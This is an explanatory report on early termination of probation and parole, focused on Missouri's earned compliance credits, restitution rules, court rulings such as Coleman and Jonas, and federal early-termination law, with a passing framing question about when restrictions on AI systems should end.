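# Earned compliance credits and early termination of community supervision, and whether restrictions on AI systems should have end points

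## What is community supervision, and why did states look for ways to end it sooner?

Community supervision is the part of a criminal sentence that a person serves outside prison, under rules that an officer checks they follow. About 3,681,900 American adults, or one in 73, were under supervision at the end of 2024, according to the latest count from the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026). The rules, known as conditions, include reporting to the officer, taking drug tests and paying restitution to a victim. Breaking one can send a person to prison, so each extra month of supervision is another month in which a missed appointment carries that risk.

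Since the 2000s, many states have passed laws that let people leave supervision early, often as a reward for following the rules. Developers and governments that place limits on AI systems also face the questions of when a restriction should end and whether good conduct should end it. For supervision, legislatures have tried several answers, and researchers have measured some of the results.

The number of people under supervision has been falling for years. In 2014 one adult in 52 was under supervision, and Kaeble finds a 24 percent decline since then among agencies that reported throughout. The Prison Policy Initiative (2026), an advocacy group, corrected the federal data and puts the decline at nearly a third since a peak in 2009. In correcting the data, it found that many states had more people on probation than they had reported. The official counts before and after 2023 are not fully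 comparable, because that year the Bureau added 285 agencies that supervise people convicted of minor offences, which raised the probation count by about 120,000.

### The kinds of supervision

Probation is supervision in place of prison. A judge imposes it at sentencing and sets its conditions and length within statutory limits. It is by far the largest category of community supervision, with 3,030,500 adults at the end of 2024.

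Parole is supervision after early release from prison, and it covered 663,800 adults at the same date. A parole board decides on the release and sets the conditions. The length of parole is usually whatever remains of the prison sentence, so nobody chooses it to suit the person. A Senate committee complained in 1983 that this left the length of federal parole to "almost sheer accident".

Missouri also has conditional release. State law sets aside the last part of a prison sentence for the person to serve in the community, under conditions set by the parole board. Even prisoners the board never paroles therefore normally leave under supervision.

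Supervised release is the main form of community supervision in the federal system. Congress created it in 1984 to replace federal parole. The judge sets its length and conditions at sentencing, and it begins after the prison term ends, whereas parole replaces part of the prison term. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, found that in fiscal year 2025 the average term of supervised release was 46 months, following an average of 61 months in prison. On 30 September 2025, 119,532 people were under federal post-conviction supervision of all kinds. Of these, 90 percent were on supervised release, 9 percent were on probation, and a small number were still on parole.

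States use other names too. Oregon has "post-prison supervision". The parole board sets its conditions and length for people who served more than a year in a state prison, and local authorities handle people who served less.

An officer who believes that someone has broken a condition of supervision can send a violation report to the court or parole board, which may then hold a hearing without a jury. The court or board can leave supervision unchanged, tighten the conditions, or order a revocation, which ends supervision and sends the person to prison. A "technical violation", a breach that is not a crime, such as failing to report or failing a drug test, can lead to revocation.

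Revocations are common. Kaeble found that 18 percent of people leaving probation in 2024, and 29 percent of those leaving parole, went to prison or jail. Those shares exclude exits whose type agencies did not report, which made up 39 percent of probation exits. In the federal system, 34 percent of the 53,087 cases closed in fiscal 2025 ended in revocation, mostly for technical violations. The federal definition is somewhat broader, since a judge who revokes supervision does not always impose a prison term.

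### Missouri before 2012

Missouri's prisons held 14,074 people in 1990 and 30,446 in 2005, after which growth nearly stopped. Spending on corrections rose by almost 250 percent between 1990 and 2009. In June 2011 state leaders set up a bipartisan Working Group on Sentencing and Corrections, made up of lawmakers, judges and officials, to look for the causes of this growth. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation that later evaluated the resulting law, helped the group analyse the state's data.

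The group found that 71 percent of the people who entered Missouri's prisons in 2010 did so because their probation (31 percent) or parole (40 percent) had been revoked, according to *An Assessment of Earned Discharge Community Supervision Policies in Oregon and Missouri* (Olsen, Hull and colleagues, 2022). Technical violations accounted for 43 percent of all admissions, or about three in five of the revocations. Revocations made up a smaller share of prison admissions nationally, at nearly 44 percent in 2021.

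Between 2005 and 2010, roughly 80 percent of Missouri's revocations happened within the person's first two years under supervision, but the average probation term was four and a half years. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Missouri Policy Shortens Probation and Parole Terms, Protects Public Safety* gives separately calculated averages of 53 months on probation and 42 months on parole in 2012. Those averages cover only people whose offences, mostly lower-level felonies, would have qualified them for the credits introduced later. On either measure, the average probation term lasted more than two years beyond the period in which most failures happened.

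This pattern shows that officers, who supervised an average of 70 people each in 2012, were spending much of their time on people whom courts and the board rarely had reason to send to prison. The later years of supervision may still have been useful. People who are likely to fail tend to fail early and leave the group, so the low failure rate among those who remain can't be used to tell whether supervision was helping to prevent failures.

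In December 2011 the Working Group proposed taking 30 days off a term for every 30 days of compliance. The Missouri Sentencing and Corrections Oversight Commission (2013), which the legislature created to oversee the reform, recorded the reasoning. The prospect of leaving early would motivate people to follow the rules. Discharging those who did would let officers focus on high-risk cases and on the early months of supervision, when people are most likely to commit a new crime or break a condition.

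The proposal came with two others. One let officers impose short jail stays for violations without going through revocation. The other sent most people on probation to a 120-day programme on their first revocation for a technical violation, instead of a longer prison term. This second measure, which official documents call a "cap", limited the punishment for a violation but not the length of supervision. The legislature passed the package almost unanimously, and Governor Jay Nixon signed it on 6 July 2012. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Safety in Missouri* (2012), a short account of the new law, identifies failures on supervision as the leading driver of the state's prison admissions.

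Oregon adopted the same remedy a year later. Its prison population had grown by about half since 2000, and a state commission found that officers had few ways to reward people who complied.

### Early termination since the 1800s

Early termination, a decision to end a term of supervision before its end date, is about as old as supervision itself. Jacob Schuman, in *Terminating Supervision Early* (2025), traces it to Alexander Maconochie, a British official who in 1836 visited the penal colony of Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. After a fixed period, prisoners there could apply for a "ticket of leave", which freed them from forced labour but kept them under close surveillance. The authorities sent a large share of them back for violations.

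Maconochie wanted prisoners to earn the ticket with marks for good behaviour, and to keep earning rewards after release. A holder who went two or three years without an indictable offence would exchange a lower ticket for a higher one. A clean police record or long service with one employer would shorten the wait. The greatest reward was complete freedom ahead of time. He put the scheme into practice as governor of the prison colony on Norfolk Island, where he had found that ticket-holders with nothing further to earn were at risk of becoming idle.

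New York based its Elmira Reformatory, created in 1876, on Maconochie's ideas. Its managers released prisoners on parole and then usually granted "absolute release" after six months of satisfactory conduct. Zebulon Brockway, the first superintendent, thought a longer minimum would discourage the average parolee and a shorter one would not steady him. According to an 1889 report, 1,389 parolees had left supervision early and only 266 had served their full terms. These figures exclude parolees who were returned to prison, so they overstate a new parolee's chance of leaving supervision early. According to later accounts, Brockway also used brutal punishments inside the prison.

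Probation began in Boston in 1841, when a cobbler named John Augustus stood surety for a man charged with being a "common drunkard". Augustus counselled the man for three weeks, and the judge was impressed and dropped the usual jail term. Augustus went on to do the same for hundreds of others, and he worried about ending supervision too soon. In a group of cases against young offenders, the county attorney pressed to finish quickly, but Augustus argued for a long postponement because he wanted "ample time to test the promises of these youth".

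By 1908 the highest court in Massachusetts was dealing with the opposite worry, that a probation case could be kept open indefinitely. A man was on probation for assaulting his wife, and she testified that all was now well between them. The trial judge agreed that probation seemed to have achieved its object but kept the case open so that he could sentence the man at any time. The higher court ordered the judge to pass sentence at once. Schuman reads the decision as imposing a duty to end probation when the person has reformed. The order was narrower, since it ended the open-ended threat but did not spare the man a sentence.

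Congress's Parole Act of 1910 kept parolees under supervision until their sentences expired, while the Probation Act of 1925 allowed judges to discharge people on probation early. Adult parolees got a similar chance at early discharge in 1958, partly to relieve officers of "unnecessary work". In 1976 Congress went further and required the Parole Commission to review each parolee's case annually after two years of supervision. After five years, the commission had to end supervision unless it held a hearing and found that the person was likely to commit a crime.

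Critics on the left thought that federal parole boards were inconsistent and biased, and critics on the right doubted that prison reforms anyone. In 1984 both groups won a system of fixed prison terms, with supervised release in place of parole. Judges kept the power to end supervision early, and Schuman favours wider use of it. His history is stronger evidence that officials have always had this option than of how often they used it, because counts like Elmira's are rare.

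### Four ways to end a term early

Today a term of supervision can end early in one of four ways, and they differ in how much depends on somebody's judgement.

A judge or a parole board can decide, case by case, that a person no longer needs supervision. Federal judges have this power once someone has served a year of supervised release. Under this approach, the person serves the full term unless an official reviews the case and agrees to end it early.

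An agency can instead review at a fixed date whether a person has met set goals. In Oregon, the corrections department alerts the county when someone nears the midpoint of an eligible term, and the county checks whether the person has paid restitution, avoided recent sanctions and kept up with their case plan. Officials still have to agree that the person has met the goals.

Credits awarded by formula leave less to judgment. In Missouri, for example, each month without a recorded breach takes a fixed number of days off the term, which ends when the time served and the days earned add up to its full length. Some states award days for completing drug treatment or another programme. Oregon introduced credits in 2013 but dropped them two years later because its agencies found the calculations cumbersome.

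A legal cap sets a maximum term that applies regardless of the person's conduct, so no one has to assess whether they had a spotless record or a string of minor violations. A cap can be combined with the other methods. In 2017, a group on community corrections convened by the Harvard Kennedy School recommended a maximum term, with earlier release for people who had achieved the goals in their case plans.

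Earned discharge is release from supervision before the end date because a person has complied or completed set goals. It can come through reviews, credits, or decisions by judges or boards. The Pew Charitable Trusts counted at least 38 states with some form of it. Courts or corrections officials could grant it in 25 of them, and the other 13 used credits or a set number of days off.

The number of people who leave early is harder to establish. Schuman estimates from limited data that the usual rate of early termination is between 10 and 20 percent, and the federal figure for 2025 was 18 percent of closed cases. National statistics do not help much, because the Bureau of Justice Statistics' report for 2022 counted early terminations only within a category of "unsatisfactory" exits, alongside revocations and deportations. Missouri is easier to study because its corrections department recorded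 who left on credits and when. It was one of the 13 states with a formula, and unlike most states it offered earned discharge to people on parole as well as on probation.

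## How do Missouri's earned compliance credits work?

Section 217.703 of the Missouri Revised Statutes, *Earned compliance credits awarded, when* (2024), takes 30 days off a term of probation, parole or conditional release for each full calendar month of compliance. The Division of Probation and Parole must award the credits to everyone who qualifies. When time served and credits add up to the full term, the sentencing court or the parole board must discharge the person if they have completed two years of supervision and paid any restitution.

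The division first awarded credits on 1 October 2012. People already under supervision began earning them that day and received none for earlier months, however good their record.

The formula depends on several decisions by officers, prosecutors and judges, so it is less mechanical than it looks. Most of the disputes that have reached Missouri's highest court concern one of those decisions.

### Who can earn credits

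Eligibility depends mainly on the offence. Missouri grades felonies from class A, the most serious, to class E. People under supervision for a class D or E felony can earn credits, as can people under supervision for a drug offence of any class.

The legislature made some offences ineligible for credits. According to the Missouri Department of Corrections' *Early Discharge/ Earned Compliance Credit*, they include incest, child abuse, first-degree stalking, invasion of privacy, several sexual offences and second-degree assault with a deadly weapon. People under lifetime supervision can't earn credits either.

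For some other offences, including second-degree involuntary manslaughter, second-degree domestic assault and any felony under the state's weapons laws, the person earns credits unless the sentencing court decides otherwise. When the two chambers passed their first versions of the policy in March 2012, *Missouri lawmakers back corrections overhaul plans* (2012), from the radio station KBIA, described the credits as a benefit for "non-violent" people, but the final law was broader.

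To exclude someone in this group, the court must find that the offence, or the person's history and character, makes a longer term necessary to protect the public or guide the person. The judge can raise the matter or the prosecutor can ask, either before the first month in which the person could earn a credit or later at a hearing about a violation. The person earns no credits while the court is deciding. If the court rules in their favour, credits start the following month, and the law does not provide for recovering the months in between. A prosecutor who asks for an exclusion and loses can therefore still delay the person's discharge.

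The eligibility rules exclude Black people more often than white people. Olsen and colleagues found that 84 percent of white people who left supervision in 2018 had been eligible for credits, compared with 74 percent of Black people. The law doesn't mention race, so the gap must come from the offences for which people were under supervision, from judges' findings, or from both. The eligibility figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from differences in offending and how much from differences in how police and prosecutors charge people.

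The lists have also become harder to read over time. The 2013 text of *Earned compliance credits awarded, when*, in the Missouri Revised Statutes, made the credits available to people convicted of class C and D felonies. Missouri then rewrote its criminal code, effective 1 January 2017, and the current text refers to classes D and E. People sentenced before 2017 keep the eligibility they had, so an officer may need to know the date of a sentence as well as the offence. For example, under the department's public guidance, second-degree statutory rape automatically excludes people sentenced from 2017 onwards, while the court decides in older cases. The statute lists the offence, without any date, among those that a court may exclude.

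### What counts as a compliant month

A month counts as compliant if the officer submits no initial violation report or notice of citation (a shorter record of a breach) and the prosecutor files no motion to revoke or suspend supervision. This legal definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of compliance, which is keeping the conditions of supervision. A person earns no credit for a month in which they are in custody, or for time as an "absconder", someone who has left home without permission and whose whereabouts are unknown because they are avoiding supervision.

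Some judges had tried to apply the ordinary meaning of "compliance." In *State ex rel. Linda Parrott v. The Honorable Sandra Martinez* (2016), the judge had a standing order that denied credits to anyone who owed court costs or restitution. At a hearing in October 2015, she explained that a person who wasn't doing what the court had ordered wasn't in compliance. The state's court of appeals took the narrower view that a person complies as long as nobody has filed one of the listed documents.

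In *State of Missouri ex rel. Coleman v. Wexler Horn* (2019), the Supreme Court of Missouri had to decide what those documents were. The case concerned April Coleman, who pleaded guilty in October 2013 to distributing a controlled substance and received five years' probation. The division calculated that she would leave supervision on 1 May 2016 if she earned a credit every month. Officers call this the "optimal" discharge date, as opposed to the "earned" date, which counts only the credits earned so far.

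Between April 2015 and April 2016 the division issued Coleman four notices of citation. Each was less than a page long, and together they recorded positive marijuana tests, admitted marijuana use, unpaid supervision fees and failures to report. None led to court action. In June 2016 an officer wrote a three-page "field violation report" that recommended suspending her probation and arresting her. The alleged breach was failing to report, for which officers had already cited her three times. The trial court suspended her probation and eventually scheduled a revocation hearing for February 2018.

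Coleman argued that by then she was no longer on probation. At the time, the definition of compliance mentioned violation reports but not citations. The Supreme Court agreed that the two documents differed in form, content and purpose. She had therefore earned a credit every month, and her term had ended on 1 May 2016. A Missouri court loses its power to revoke probation when the term ends, so the trial court could only discharge her. The dissenting judges thought compliance meant keeping all the conditions, which Coleman hadn't done. The majority replied that the legislature could have written the law that way but didn't.

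By the time of the ruling, the legislature had changed the definition. Since 28 August 2018, a person who receives a notice of citation has lost that month's credit, as with a violation report. The change would probably have altered the result for Coleman. Without credits for four months, her discharge date would have moved from 1 May to about 1 July 2016, and the June violation report would have arrived while she was still on probation.

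The amendment removed one source of arbitrariness, because whether a month counts no longer depends on which of two forms the officer uses. But the officer still chooses whether to write anything, so two people who each miss an appointment can get different discharge dates if one officer files a citation and the other gives a verbal warning.

### How the sum works

A person usually loses one month's credit after a violation report. Credits resume on the first day of the month after the report if there is no hearing, or if the court or board holds one and leaves the person under supervision.

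The first of these cases to reach the Supreme Court of Missouri concerned how long a report stops the credits. Ryan Amorine asked the court to stop a revocation hearing, saying that his credits had already ended his probation. The State of Missouri argued in its *SC95301 State brief* (2016) that he had earned no credits from June 2013, when an officer submitted a violation report, until after September 2014. On that view, a single report would have stopped his credits for more than a year. The court found that the division should have discharged Amorine on his optimal date. In *State ex rel. Travis Jonas v. Dean Minor* (2020), the court relied on that ruling for the principle that a projected date holds as long as nothing interrupts the credits.

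For simplicity, the calculations below use 30-day months. They include no credit for the first month because supervision usually begins partway through a calendar month, and that partial month earns none.

| Full term | Record | Credits earned | Term ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | No reports or citations | 30 months | About 31 months |
| 60 months | Reports in three separate months | 28 months | 32 months |
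| 36 months | No reports or citations | 23 months, of which 12 are enough | 24 months |
| 60 months | Found ineligible in month 28 | 27 months, all cancelled | 60 months |

In the first case, the person has 29 months of credit after serving 30 months, for a total of 59, and completes the 60-month term the next month. Coleman's real dates fit this pattern, since her optimal discharge date fell about thirty and a half months into a 60-month term.

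More generally, if T is the full term in months and v is the number of months after the first that earned no credit, the person leaves after about (T + 1 + v) ÷ 2 months, but never before month 24. Losing a 30-day credit delays discharge by only about 15 days, because the person earns new credits during the extra time. Three reports in a five-year term add about six weeks of supervision.

The two-year minimum further reduces the effect of a violation report on people with shorter terms. Someone with a 36-month term would have enough credits after about 19 months but has to wait until month 24. That person could earn no credit in eleven of the months after the first and still leave at month 24, as long as none of the violations led to a harsher outcome. The minimum sets the earliest discharge date for terms of less than about four years, and credits do not shorten terms of two years or less.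 The incentive to comply each month is therefore strongest for people with the longest terms.

After a hearing on a violation, the court or board cancels all the credits a person has earned if it revokes supervision, or if a court sends someone on probation to the 120-day programme. It also cancels them if it continues supervision but finds that the violation shows the need for a longer term.

The last row of the table shows the effect that finding can have. After 28 months without a report, the person has 27 months of credit and needs three more months without one to leave. An officer then reports a violation, and at the hearing the judge allows probation to continue but finds the person ineligible for credits. The person loses all 27 months of credit and has 32 months left to serve. The finding delays discharge by 29 months, while an ordinary report in the same month would have delayed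 it by a few weeks at most. The statute provides no intermediate option.

### Restitution

People who owe restitution to a victim must pay it in full before they can leave supervision early. The original law on credits didn't mention restitution and required discharge once the credits completed the term. A separate statute barred courts from releasing anyone from probation who still owed restitution, so the two laws conflicted for several years.

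The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *State ex rel. Kevin Hillman v. The Honorable John D. Beger* (2019), resolved the conflict in favour of victims. It decided two cases of property damage together. Nettie Pallai had a five-year term and owed $5,104. She had agreed to pay at least $50 a month but had paid only sporadically. A judge agreed that her credits entitled her to discharge, and the prosecutor, Hillman, challenged the decision. Erica Long had a three-year term and was ordered to pay $300 to a county law enforcement restitution fund, along with court costs and another small payment. Her judge had refused to discharge her.

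The court held that people who owe restitution continue to earn credits but can't use them until they have paid in full. It reasoned that the restitution law was more specific than the credit law, that the legislature had strengthened it after creating the credits, and that its purpose was to compensate victims. By then, the legislature had already written the same requirement into section 217.703, effective August 2018.

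The rule protects victims, but it makes the length of supervision depend partly on a person's income. At $50 a month, Pallai would have needed about 102 months to pay her debt. The longest probation she could have served was 72 months, her five-year term plus a single one-year extension. Even if she had made every minimum payment on time, she would have served the whole term with no benefit from the credits. Someone with the same record who could pay at once could have left after about 31 months.

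The statute blocks discharge for unpaid restitution but not for unpaid court costs or supervision fees. Officers can still report a failure to pay those costs or fees as a violation, as they did in one of Coleman's citations.

Treatment courts, which supervise people through a programme for addiction or mental illness, have had their own rule since December 2018. A person who enters one can't use any credits until they leave it. The credits that built up in the meantime count in full if the person completes the programme, but the corrections department applies none if the court removes the person.

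### Ending the term, and correcting mistakes

At least twice a year, the division must recalculate how much of the term remains and tell the person. At least 60 days before the discharge date, it must also notify the court, the parole board and, in probation cases, the prosecutor. They can act on a violation during that time. If none of them acts, the person leaves supervision.

The statute bars any appeal against the award or loss of credits. The department advises people who think their credit total is wrong to discuss it with their supervising officer.

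Travis Jonas's case shows how badly this can go wrong. In July 2012 he pleaded guilty to identity theft, and the court suspended a seven-year prison sentence and put him on probation for five years. He was slow to pay restitution, and the prosecutor and his probation officer both raised this with the court in 2013. He lost two months of credit because of those filings.

By the end of March 2015 Jonas had served 992 days and earned 28 credits, worth 840 days. The total of 1,832 days was seven more than his term, but he stayed on probation because he still owed restitution, and the court could still have revoked it. He made his last payment on 2 November 2015. Three days later the prosecutor withdrew a pending motion to revoke his probation for non-payment, but nobody discharged him.

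In mid-December police arrested him for identity theft, forgery and passing a bad cheque. In January 2016 his probation officer reported the arrest and his failure to complete a required assessment. The court suspended his probation in February 2016, revoked it in May 2017 and sent him to prison for the seven years. He was still there in June 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled four to three that his probation had ended in November 2015 and ordered his release.

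The state's lawyers made three main arguments. They said that the ban on appeals prevented Jonas from challenging the calculation, but the court held that the ban did not apply to habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a court to examine whether their detention is lawful. They also said that the division's calculated discharge date of 15 March 2016 should stand, but the majority found that it was wrong, partly because a June 2015 report had left out all his credits. Finally, they said that nobody could leave probation until the court and prosecutor had received 60 days' notice, which the division had never sent. The majority answered that the division's failure to do its duty couldn't lengthen a person's probation.

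The argument about notice is the most difficult of the three. If the division had sent notice on 5 November 2015, the 60 days would have ended in early January 2016, so on the state's reading the prosecutor could have responded to the December arrest. The division may also be unable to give 60 days' notice when the discharge date depends on a final payment that could arrive at any time. The majority's approach protects people against official delay, but when restitution is the last requirement, it can leave the court and prosecutor with no warning.

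Judge W. Brent Powell, writing for the three dissenters, objected that credits shorten a term only when the division awards them. He pointed out that Jonas had never raised the subject at his revocation hearing, where his lawyer said that the probation would expire in July 2017. Powell thought Jonas could have asked a court to order the division to award the credits. He warned that trial judges would now have to make a complex calculation of credits before every revocation. The majority thought judges would need only a calendar, the court's list of filings and subtraction.

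The case record partly supports Powell's point about complexity. In November 2013 a single report gave Jonas two earned dates and two optimal dates, and the court could not tell why there were two of each. A probation officer who reviewed the file later testified to another date, 24 May 2015. The Supreme Court's calculation put it in April 2015. Jonas's lawyer had missed the credits altogether. If experienced officials can disagree about the end date, a person under supervision has little chance of spotting a mistake. Jonas spent more than three years in prison before anyone corrected the one in his case.

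Olsen and colleagues found the same problem outside the courts, where staff described the rules on credits as confusing. The calculation is short, but its inputs are hard to determine, such as which version of the offence list applies, what a hearing decided and whether a payment has arrived.

### How many people leave early

Despite the mistakes, credits have become the normal way for eligible people to finish supervision. Olsen and colleagues found that about 80 percent of eligible people who completed supervision successfully did so through credits. That figure leaves out people whose supervision was revoked, so it does not mean that a person starting supervision has an 80 percent chance of leaving early.

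The Pew Charitable Trusts counted more than 36,000 people who shortened their terms in the policy's first three years, by an average of 14 months, or about 42,000 years of supervision in total. The average reduction was about half of the 29 months that a person with a five-year term and a clean record can earn. Shorter terms, months without credit and unpaid restitution would all lower the average. People who were already partway through a term in 2012 also had fewer months left to earn credits.

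The number of people under supervision in the state fell by 18 percent over the same period, and officers' caseloads fell with it. In its evaluation, Pew attributed the decline to the credits, which were probably the main cause, given how many people left early. But the supervised population was also shrinking nationally, so some of the decline might have happened without the credits. Pew found no evident harm to public safety.

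### The law in 2026

The current version of section 217.703 has been in force since 28 August 2022, when Senate Bill 775 took effect. The formula's main features, 30 days of credit for each compliant month and a two-year minimum, have not changed since 2012. The legislature has mostly made credits harder to earn or use, and the 2018 changes on citations and restitution had the largest effect. Together, the 2018 and 2022 amendments also specified that a month in custody earns no credit and that a report of absconding counts as a violation report. Neither provision was in the version that the Supreme Court applied to Coleman.

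Several legislators have tried to replace the credits with a simpler system. Senator Washington proposed an "earned discharge" from probation in the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1130* (2022) and again in 2023. Senate Bill 432, a 2025 bill on the same subject, went to a committee on 17 February and got no further, according to *Missouri 2025 Regular Session All Bills* (2025), a listing by the legislative tracking service LegiPlex.

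The idea returned in 2026 as Senate Bill 1357. According to the tracking service Legilist's summary, *SB 1357* (2026), the bill would replace the monthly credits with a notice from the division to the court once a person had completed 24 months of probation and was complying with its terms. Under the 2025 version, according to BillTrack50 (2025), the prosecutor would have had 30 days to ask for a hearing. If the prosecutor did not, the court would have had to discharge the person within 60 days of the notice.

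Under the bill, a compliant person with a five-year probation term would leave after a little over two years instead of about 31 months. The bill would also remove the monthly calculation that has caused so much litigation. But prosecutors would gain a routine chance to contest each discharge, and people on parole and conditional release would lose their credits without getting the new notice in return. LegiPlex's *Missouri Senate Bill SB1357* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to a committee on 27 January.

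Senator Hudson's bill for the same session, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1074*, would instead repeal section 217.703 without replacing it. The bill reprints the section as it then stood, and that text matches the 2022 version, so the legislature did not amend it in the 2025 session.

The legislature passed two broad criminal justice acts in 2026, and the governor signed both. Neither act lists section 217.703 among the sections it amends, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's summaries of *SB 888* (2026) and *HB 2637* (2026). HB 2637 rewrites the sections on second-degree assault, first-degree stalking, child endangerment and child abuse, which section 217.703 uses to define who is excluded, so it may slightly change who can earn credits without changing the formula.

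Senate Bill 888 could affect the credits indirectly. From 1 January 2028, the minimum share of a sentence that people must spend in prison will depend on the class of their felony, according to the MOST Policy Initiative's *2026 Legislative Recap* (2026), a Missouri research group's review of the session. Anyone whose minimum rises will have less parole for credits to shorten. The review, published on 1 June, lists no repeal of the credits among the session's public safety laws, and the 2022 text appears to remain in force.

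## How do judges' decisions, midpoint reviews and legal caps end supervision?

Missouri's formula applies without a request. Federal supervision continues to its end date unless somebody asks a judge to end it early and the judge agrees. Reviews on a set date fall between these two approaches, and legal caps apply regardless of conduct. The choice of design affects how many people leave early and whether people with similar records leave at similar times.

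### The federal tests

Title 18 of the United States Code lets judges end supervision early, under section 3564(c) for probation and section 3583(e)(1) for supervised release. A judge can end probation for a misdemeanour at any time. A person on probation for a felony, or on supervised release for any offence, must complete one year first. The judge must also find that both the person's conduct and the interest of justice justify ending supervision.

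For supervised release, the judge must also weigh most of the factors that guide sentencing, including the offence, the person's history, deterrence, public protection, the person's need for treatment or training, restitution, and the need to avoid unjustified differences in how similar people are treated. Congress left out punishment for the original crime. In *Esteras v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges may not use supervised release for retribution because of this omission, so a judge who refuses early termination must give a forward-looking reason, such as a continuing risk.

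The one-year minimum applies even when Congress has required a much longer term for the offence. Courts have held that a judge can end a mandatory eight-year term of supervision after the first year.

However, the statute doesn't tell the judge to review the case. As Schuman points out, the supervised person or their probation officer has to file a request. The judge doesn't have to mention this option, and the standard federal judgment form doesn't mention it. People who can't afford a lawyer have a right to one when they face revocation or harsher conditions, but not when they ask to end supervision early. Jabari Zakiya, a former federal prisoner whom Schuman quotes, said that "most people don't know" they can apply.

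Under the federal parole system that supervised release replaced, the Parole Commission had to review each case on a schedule. If it missed a deadline, the parolee could ask a court to compel it to act. Some courts went further and suspended supervision until the commission held the required hearing. The commission's guidelines recommended ending supervision after two years for people in the lowest risk group and three years for everyone else, provided there was no sign of new crime or a serious violation. The rule on reviews, which FindLaw reproduces, still covers the few people who remain on federal parole.

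Congress did not explain why it dropped the automatic reviews. Schuman thinks it wanted to spare judges the work, since judges have many other cases while the commission dealt only with parole. If so, Congress reduced judges' work by relying on people under supervision to know the law.

### The presumption at 18 and 42 months

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to make up for the lack of a schedule. Thomas Cohen, who heads a data branch in the office that administers the federal courts, describes two rounds of this policy in *Early Termination* (2024). In 2003 the conference encouraged officers to request early termination as soon as the law allowed it for people who had met their conditions, settled back into the community and posed no foreseeable risk.

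In 2005 it added a presumption in favour of early termination at two points. After 18 months, the presumption covers people who present no identified risk to the public or to victims and have no moderate or serious violations. After 42 months, it covers people with no such violations, and the two additional years without one replace the separate finding about risk. The presumption excludes career offenders and people with violent offences.

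The 2005 policy also covers people who still owe fines or restitution, as long as they are otherwise suitable and are keeping up with their payments. In Missouri, the same people would have to pay in full first.

Judges don't have to follow the policy, and nobody can enforce it in court, but people still cite it. In January 2025, a man named Crisp asked to end his supervised release after about seventeen months. According to Midpage's *United States v. Crisp*, he cited Cohen's research and the policy's language about people who have shown a "willingness and capability to remain lawful beyond the period of supervision".

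The policy's effect is hard to isolate. Cohen calculates early terminations as a share of successful closures, meaning cases that ended without a revocation. That share was 12 to 13 percent in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and reached 21 percent in 2005. Between 2005 and 2009, when the new presumption should have had its clearest effect, the share fell to 18 percent. It then rose to 25 percent in 2019 and 28 percent in 2023. Officers and judges may have taken years to adopt the policy, or something else may have caused the later rise.

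The increase looks smaller over a longer period. Schuman calculates that 40 percent of federal parolees who completed supervision successfully in 1979 left early, compared with 25 percent of people on supervised release in 2022. The two groups had committed different mixes of offences and served under different sentencing laws, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of losing automatic review. But it does show that judges could double the 2000 rate of early termination and still fall well short of the rate under the old system.

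Even people who leave early usually stay well past 18 months. In Cohen's data, they had terms averaging 50 months and served an average of 31, with half serving nearly 28 months or longer. People who completed their terms had terms averaging 38 months. Early termination therefore tends to cut longer terms to slightly below the ordinary length.

### Does good conduct have to be exceptional?

For more than two decades, many federal courts required more than compliance to end supervision early. The rule grew out of a misreading of *United States v. Lussier* (1997), in which the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont considered whether a judge could change a restitution condition that the defendant said was illegal. In passing, the court gave "exceptionally good behavior" as an example of a change that might justify altering the terms of supervision. A year later it applied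 the phrase to early termination, reasoning that the law expects full compliance of everyone. Other appeals courts did the same.

Schuman argues that ending supervision early differs from modifying its conditions, because a modification can make the conditions harsher or milder while early termination can only help the person, and Congress wrote separate provisions for each. He also finds that full compliance was generally enough for early termination under the older systems of parole and probation.

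In *United States v. Hale* (2025), the Sixth Circuit corrected the rule for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. John Hale pleaded guilty to aggravated sexual battery in Tennessee in 2010, and the state court sentenced him to eight years in prison and supervision for life. He later travelled out of the state without updating his sex-offender registration, a federal crime, and was sentenced to another fifteen months in prison and ten years of supervised release.

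Hale started supervision in June 2018. He broke a condition once, by drinking alcohol in January 2020, and asked the court to end his supervision after four years and four months. His state probation officer, his therapist and a friend wrote in support, and the government did not oppose the request. His federal probation officer could not recommend it because office policy barred such recommendations for anyone with a sex-offence conviction. The trial judge refused the request, calling his conduct "admirable" but "far from exceptional".

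The appeals court sent the case back. It held that the statute bases the decision on conduct and the interest of justice, and does not require exceptional conduct. The federal appeals courts based in Philadelphia and San Francisco had reached the same conclusion in 2020 and 2022.

The ruling may change few outcomes. The court said exceptional behaviour is still relevant, and it might expect judges to grant early termination "generally" only when they find such behaviour or another change in circumstances. A judge who used to refuse early termination because the law required more than compliance can now refuse it as a matter of discretion.

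Schuman has the better reading of the law on whether judges should demand more than compliance before ending supervision early. The statutory test is whether there is still a reason to supervise the person, and years without a serious breach are evidence about that even when they are unremarkable, though how strong that evidence is remains a separate question. The argument for demanding more is that compliance doesn't deserve a reward, because everyone under supervision has to obey the conditions and a judge can send them to prison if they don't, but the test isn't whether the person deserves a reward.

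Some judges grant early termination without a long wait. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ended Jeffrey Ewing's supervised release after just over two years, based on his conduct since release and the interest of justice (*United States v. Jeffrey Ewing*).

### Judges who made people wait

A judge can also add a waiting period that is not in the federal statute. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Collins* (2026) describes how this worked for one man in eastern Tennessee.

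Guy Collins pleaded guilty to a crack cocaine conspiracy and began eight years of supervised release on 10 January 2022. In June 2023, without a lawyer, he asked the court to end his supervision early. The judge praised his "model behavior" and wrote that further supervision did not appear necessary for deterrence or to protect the public, but still denied the request. He cited the seriousness of the offence, Collins's criminal record and the eight-year minimum that Congress had set.

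Collins asked again in October 2024, this time with a lawyer. The judge refused in a single paragraph, because his custom was not to consider such requests until the person had served half the term. In July 2025 he refused a third request within four days. He now said that supervision was needed for deterrence and public protection, which contradicted his first decision, and he did not explain the change.

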